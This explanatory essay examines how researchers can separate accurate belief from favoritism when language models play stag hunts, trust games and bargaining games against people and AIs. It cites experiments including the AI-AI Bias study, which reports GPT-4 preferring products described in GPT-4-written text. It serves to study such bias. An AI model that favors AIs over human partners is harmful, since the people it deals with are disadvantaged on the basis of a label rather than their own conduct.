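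This comparison works only if the model's ordinary errors affect both cases equally. A preference for the letter A would look like favoritism toward AIs if A were the right answer when playing against AIs and the wrong one when playing against people. Randomizing which option gets which letter would prevent this.

The forecast may also be a product of favoritism. If a model already tends to trust AIs, its high forecast for them could be a justification for that trust. Bohren and colleagues suggest giving people accurate information to distinguish such motivated beliefs from ignorance, since someone who merely lacked information should change their mind.

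### Supplying the partner's record

Giving the model accurate information about its counterpart can also help distinguish the two. If the model plays differently toward people and AIs because of its beliefs about them, giving it the same record for both should shrink the gap, and a longer record should shrink it further. A gap that comes from favoritism should remain.

A short record of a partner's choices may not be enough to tell a best response from favoritism. Suppose a model starts by expecting 80 percent of AIs and 60 percent of people to choose stag, and gives each expectation as much weight as ten observed rounds. Its partner then chooses stag in seven of ten rounds. The model's forecast becomes (8 + 7)/20, or 75 percent, if the partner is an AI, and (6 + 7)/20, or 65 percent, if the partner is a person. Stag is the better choice only when the forecast is above two thirds, so the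 model chooses stag with the AI and hare with the person, although it favors neither and both have the same record. After 100 rounds with 70 choices of stag, the forecasts are 71 and 69 percent, and the model chooses stag with both.

In the trust game of Kumar and colleagues, one model sent less to an AI-assistant user than to a person with the same record of ten past exchanges, even though its forecast for the AI-assistant user justified sending everything. This may not be favoritism, because the model may have been less sure of that forecast than of its forecast for the person. Such doubts can be reasonable, particularly when the partner is an AI, because a developer can update a model and make its record out of date.

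Chen's experiment shows that a recipient's record can outweigh a group label. In one of the invented histories, a member of the agent's own group had always been stingy toward it and an outsider had always been generous. When the group labels were hidden at the moment of choice, the eleven stronger OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest still favored their own group. When the labels were visible, some mid-sized models favored their own group instead. GPT-4.1 went from giving the outsider 1.6 points more to giving its own group 0.5 points more. The recipients had no decision to make, though, so their records were a reason to reward them, not evidence of what they would do next.

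### Swapping labels over identical behavior

A live game allows a stricter comparison, in which the same program plays every match but is introduced as a person in half of them and as an AI in the other half. Because the program behaves the same way under both labels, a difference in the model's play can't be a response to how people and AIs really behave. The difference could come from a belief that the model brought into the game, from favoritism, or from a response to the label. If it comes from a belief, it should fade as the rounds go by.

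*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* tested human participants with programs that always cooperated, never cooperated, or copied what others had done. The group's behavior predicted the participants' cooperation, but the human or AI label did not.

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players bargained in groups of three, where two could reach an agreement without the third. In mixed groups, players labeled AI earned less than players labeled human. About 29 percent of the gap arose because they were left out of agreements more often, and 71 percent because they got worse terms when they were included. This doesn't establish favoritism, because a player who expects an AI to accept less has a selfish reason to offer it less.

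The style of written messages can also reveal or contradict the label. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had models choose between products using two descriptions, one by a person and one by a model, without saying who wrote which. GPT-4 chose the product with the GPT-4 description in 87 to 88 percent of cases. Human research assistants who saw such pairs preferred the GPT-4 description only 28 percent of the time, so higher quality probably doesn't explain GPT-4's choices. The assistants did prefer GPT-4's summaries of scientific papers 60 percent of the time, so quality may explain some of the models' preference there. A model that seems to favor AIs in a game with chat may be responding to their writing style rather than the label. To find out, a researcher has to test the same messages under both labels.

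### Whether an accurate reply can be unfair

One view is that a model does nothing objectionable if these tests show that it has accurate beliefs and gives everyone's payoff the same weight. Such a model would treat people exactly as it treats AIs if both played the same way. Bohren and colleagues note that economists sometimes call statistical discrimination "efficient discrimination" because it makes the best use of limited information. In a guessing game, it would be odd to demand that a model make the same guess against students as against AIs that all choose 0.

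The opposing view is that a model can treat an individual unfairly even when it relies on an accurate average. In the stag hunt, 60 of every 100 people choose stag. If the model chooses hare with all of them, each of the 60 gets 0 instead of 4 because of what the other 40 do, even though nothing in their own conduct justifies it.

A defender can answer that every decision under uncertainty relies on averages, and that the model also misjudges the 20 in 100 AIs that choose hare. This is convincing when the model knows nothing else about its partner and a wrong guess does little harm. It is much weaker when the model could easily check the person's own record, or when nearly all the harm falls on the person, as in the stag hunt.

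Some people may also object to the weight itself. A model with a w of 0 for everyone treats people and AIs equally, but it gives no weight to the interests of either. If it gave each partner's payoff even a tenth of the weight of its own, it would choose stag with people despite forecasting a lower chance that they will choose it too. A developer could reasonably want that, and could also want a higher w for people than for AIs, because an AI's points in a game may not benefit anyone. Setting a higher w for people would be deliberate favoritism under the definition used here.

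How widely a model is used also matters, because a person who meets one cautious player can look for another, but copies of a popular model may give that person the same answer everywhere. Laurito and colleagues warn that such small disadvantages can accumulate when discrimination in one institution reinforces discrimination in others.

### Expectations that come true

Another objection, from Arrow's version of statistical discrimination, is that a forecast may be accurate only because the model acts on it. In the stag hunt, people who learn that the model chooses hare should do the same, which makes its pessimistic forecast come true. If the model had chosen stag, people who learned this would have earned more by choosing stag too (4 points instead of 3). The model would have earned 0.2 points less per game at first, but 4 instead of 2 once they did.

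In such a case, the forecast's accuracy is a poor defense, because a more favorable forecast would have come true under the opposite policy. This argument holds only if people learn how the model plays. If they meet it once and hear nothing about its earlier games, its choice cannot change theirs.

Mistaken forecasts can also last because acting on them prevents the forecaster from seeing evidence against them. Bohren and colleagues describe learning traps in which an employer who hires few members of a group learns little about how they would perform. A model that sends nothing in a trust game never sees what its partner would have returned. In the stag hunt, it sees its partner's choice whichever option it picks, so it could discover that 70 percent of people choose stag rather than 60 percent.

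Good expectations can sustain themselves in the same way. In Chen's experiment, GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions in societies formed through live play. Chen attributes this to its opening moves. Every agent in these societies was a copy of the model and began with an even split, so the agents saw only even splits. When Chen gave it an invented history in which each group favored its own members, GPT-6 Astra gave its own group 5.6 points more than the other.
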